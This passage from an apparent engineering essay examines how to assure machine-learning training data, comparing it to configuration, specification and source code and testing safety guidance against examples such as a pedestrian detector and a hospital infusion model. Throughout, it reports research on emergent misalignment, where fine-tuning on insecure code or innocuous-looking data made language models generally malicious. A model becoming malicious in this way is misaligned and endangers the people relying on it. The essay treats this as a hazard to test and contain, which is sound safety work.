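These experiments all used language models, so they are only indirect evidence about a pedestrian detector. A carmaker that uses a large network to label images for a smaller one would still be wise to record which version of the large network it used.

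### Configuration, specification or program

The assurance that training data needs depends partly on what kind of data it is. An engineer who accepts the club's view that it is configuration data will control its versions, define the permitted values and test the combination that goes into service. These precautions are useful, but nobody can say what effect a particular training image has, whereas a pump's manufacturer can look up what each setting does. When a company trains a model for a car, it installs the weights in every vehicle but not the images, so the weights resemble configuration data more closely.

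Ashmore and colleagues argue that training data encodes requirements, so they in effect treat it as a partial specification. Assurance then means checking whether the examples cover every important situation and rule out the wrong behaviour. This view fits the experiment with educational requests, where changing the reason for the insecure code also changed the behaviour the examples specified. It also helps explain emergent misalignment, because a set of insecure programs is consistent with both an assistant that is bad at security and one that is generally malicious.

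Wang and colleagues suggest one such mechanism, in which a model learns about many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Li and colleagues dispute this. They found that instructing a model to play an evil character did not produce the same link between harmful answers and distance from the training data. Either way, a team should include examples of good behaviour outside the narrow subject, and test there too.

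Training data can also be compared to source code. The training software turns examples into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into instructions a computer can run. On this view, every change to the data creates a new release, the training software is a tool that needs its own assurance, and the team should test each new model as thoroughly as the first.

Training is less repeatable than compiling. Engineers expect a compiler to produce a program that behaves the same way each time, but in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three of the 12 open models became misaligned in one training run and not in the other. Programmers can also read source code and follow what each line does, which nobody can do with a list of random-looking numbers.

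The specification view is the most useful when a team decides what data to collect, because it helps the team see what is missing. The program view is better once the team has a working model and wants to change something. Suppose the carmaker adds 2,000 images of wheelchair users. The specification view shows that the images close a gap, and the program view shows that they could also affect how the network detects cyclists, so the carmaker has to repeat all its tests. A team that treats the images only as configuration data could miss both the gap and the need to retest.

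### The case for the guidance

A supporter of the guidance could reply that none of these experiments contradicts it, because whether data has lost a property depends on its use. A list of numbers from a model with a preference for wolves is suitable for testing a spreadsheet but not for fine-tuning an assistant. The number lists had also arguably lost explainability, one of the properties the guidance lists, since nobody reading them could say how they would affect a model.

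This defence is too broad because hardly anyone can explain the effect of a single training example, harmful or not. A lack of explainability therefore does not distinguish bad training sets from good ones. Even the specialised methods that Weckbecker and colleagues tested gave inconsistent results.

The guidance has a stronger defence in its requirements for the whole system. The third principle of version 4.0 lets an organisation either show that data has the required properties before the system uses it or build a system that can cope with data that lacks them. The organisation must also demonstrate enough resilience against unknowns. Two compulsory objectives under the fourth principle require it to investigate "emergent and unanticipated effects due to data" and to consider measures for dealing with unknowns. An organisation that follows these objectives properly will not rely on clean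 data alone.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to suggest infusion rates, and a fault in its fine-tuning data makes it suggest 50 millilitres an hour when the limit for the drug is 5. The pump rejects the rate because it checks it against a drug library that is independent of the model. The hospital doesn't need to trace the error to a training example, or even know that the training data was at fault. This check limits the harm but doesn't catch every error, since the pump would accept a rate of 4 for a patient who needs 2.

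This approach works best when the model's output is narrow enough for something else to check. If nurses can also ask the model general questions about their patients, no library contains the limits for its answers. Emergent misalignment is troublesome here because it can affect answers on almost any subject. The hospital could restrict the model to suggesting rates, which would be a better treatment than trying to inspect every training example.

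The objective on unanticipated effects is also hard to meet. The experiments suggest that the evidence should include the model's answers to questions well outside the subject of its fine-tuning data, and to the same questions in a form that resembles that data. The team could also test versions saved at several points during training, in case the problem appears late. Tests of only the intended use would have missed most of the behaviour described here, even if every test was sound.

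### Accident investigations

These hazards have been easier to demonstrate in laboratories than to find in accident records. None of the 38 accident headings in version 3.7 of the guidance mentions training data. This is only weak evidence that training data is safe, because the catalogue stops in 2021, before language models came into wide use. In the same edition, the Safety-Critical Systems Club notes that facial recognition software has had higher error rates for some racial and ethnic groups, and attributes such problems to bias in training data. That harm is spread over many people and small errors, so it is unlikely to prompt an accident investigation.

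An investigator would find it unusually hard to confirm that training data caused an accident. After the Kathmandu landing, people could compare the stored coordinates with the runway's position. If a car failed to brake for a wheelchair user, the investigator could count the images of wheelchair users in the training set, but a low count would not prove that the shortage caused the failure. A better test would be to add more images, retrain the network several times and check whether it usually detected the person. That would take time, money and the manufacturer's cooperation.

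It would also require the original data. A company that discards its training set after each release could leave an investigator without the evidence to confirm a probable cause, as happened on the Cambrian lines. The company should keep the exact training set for every model in service, along with the training settings and the random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training.
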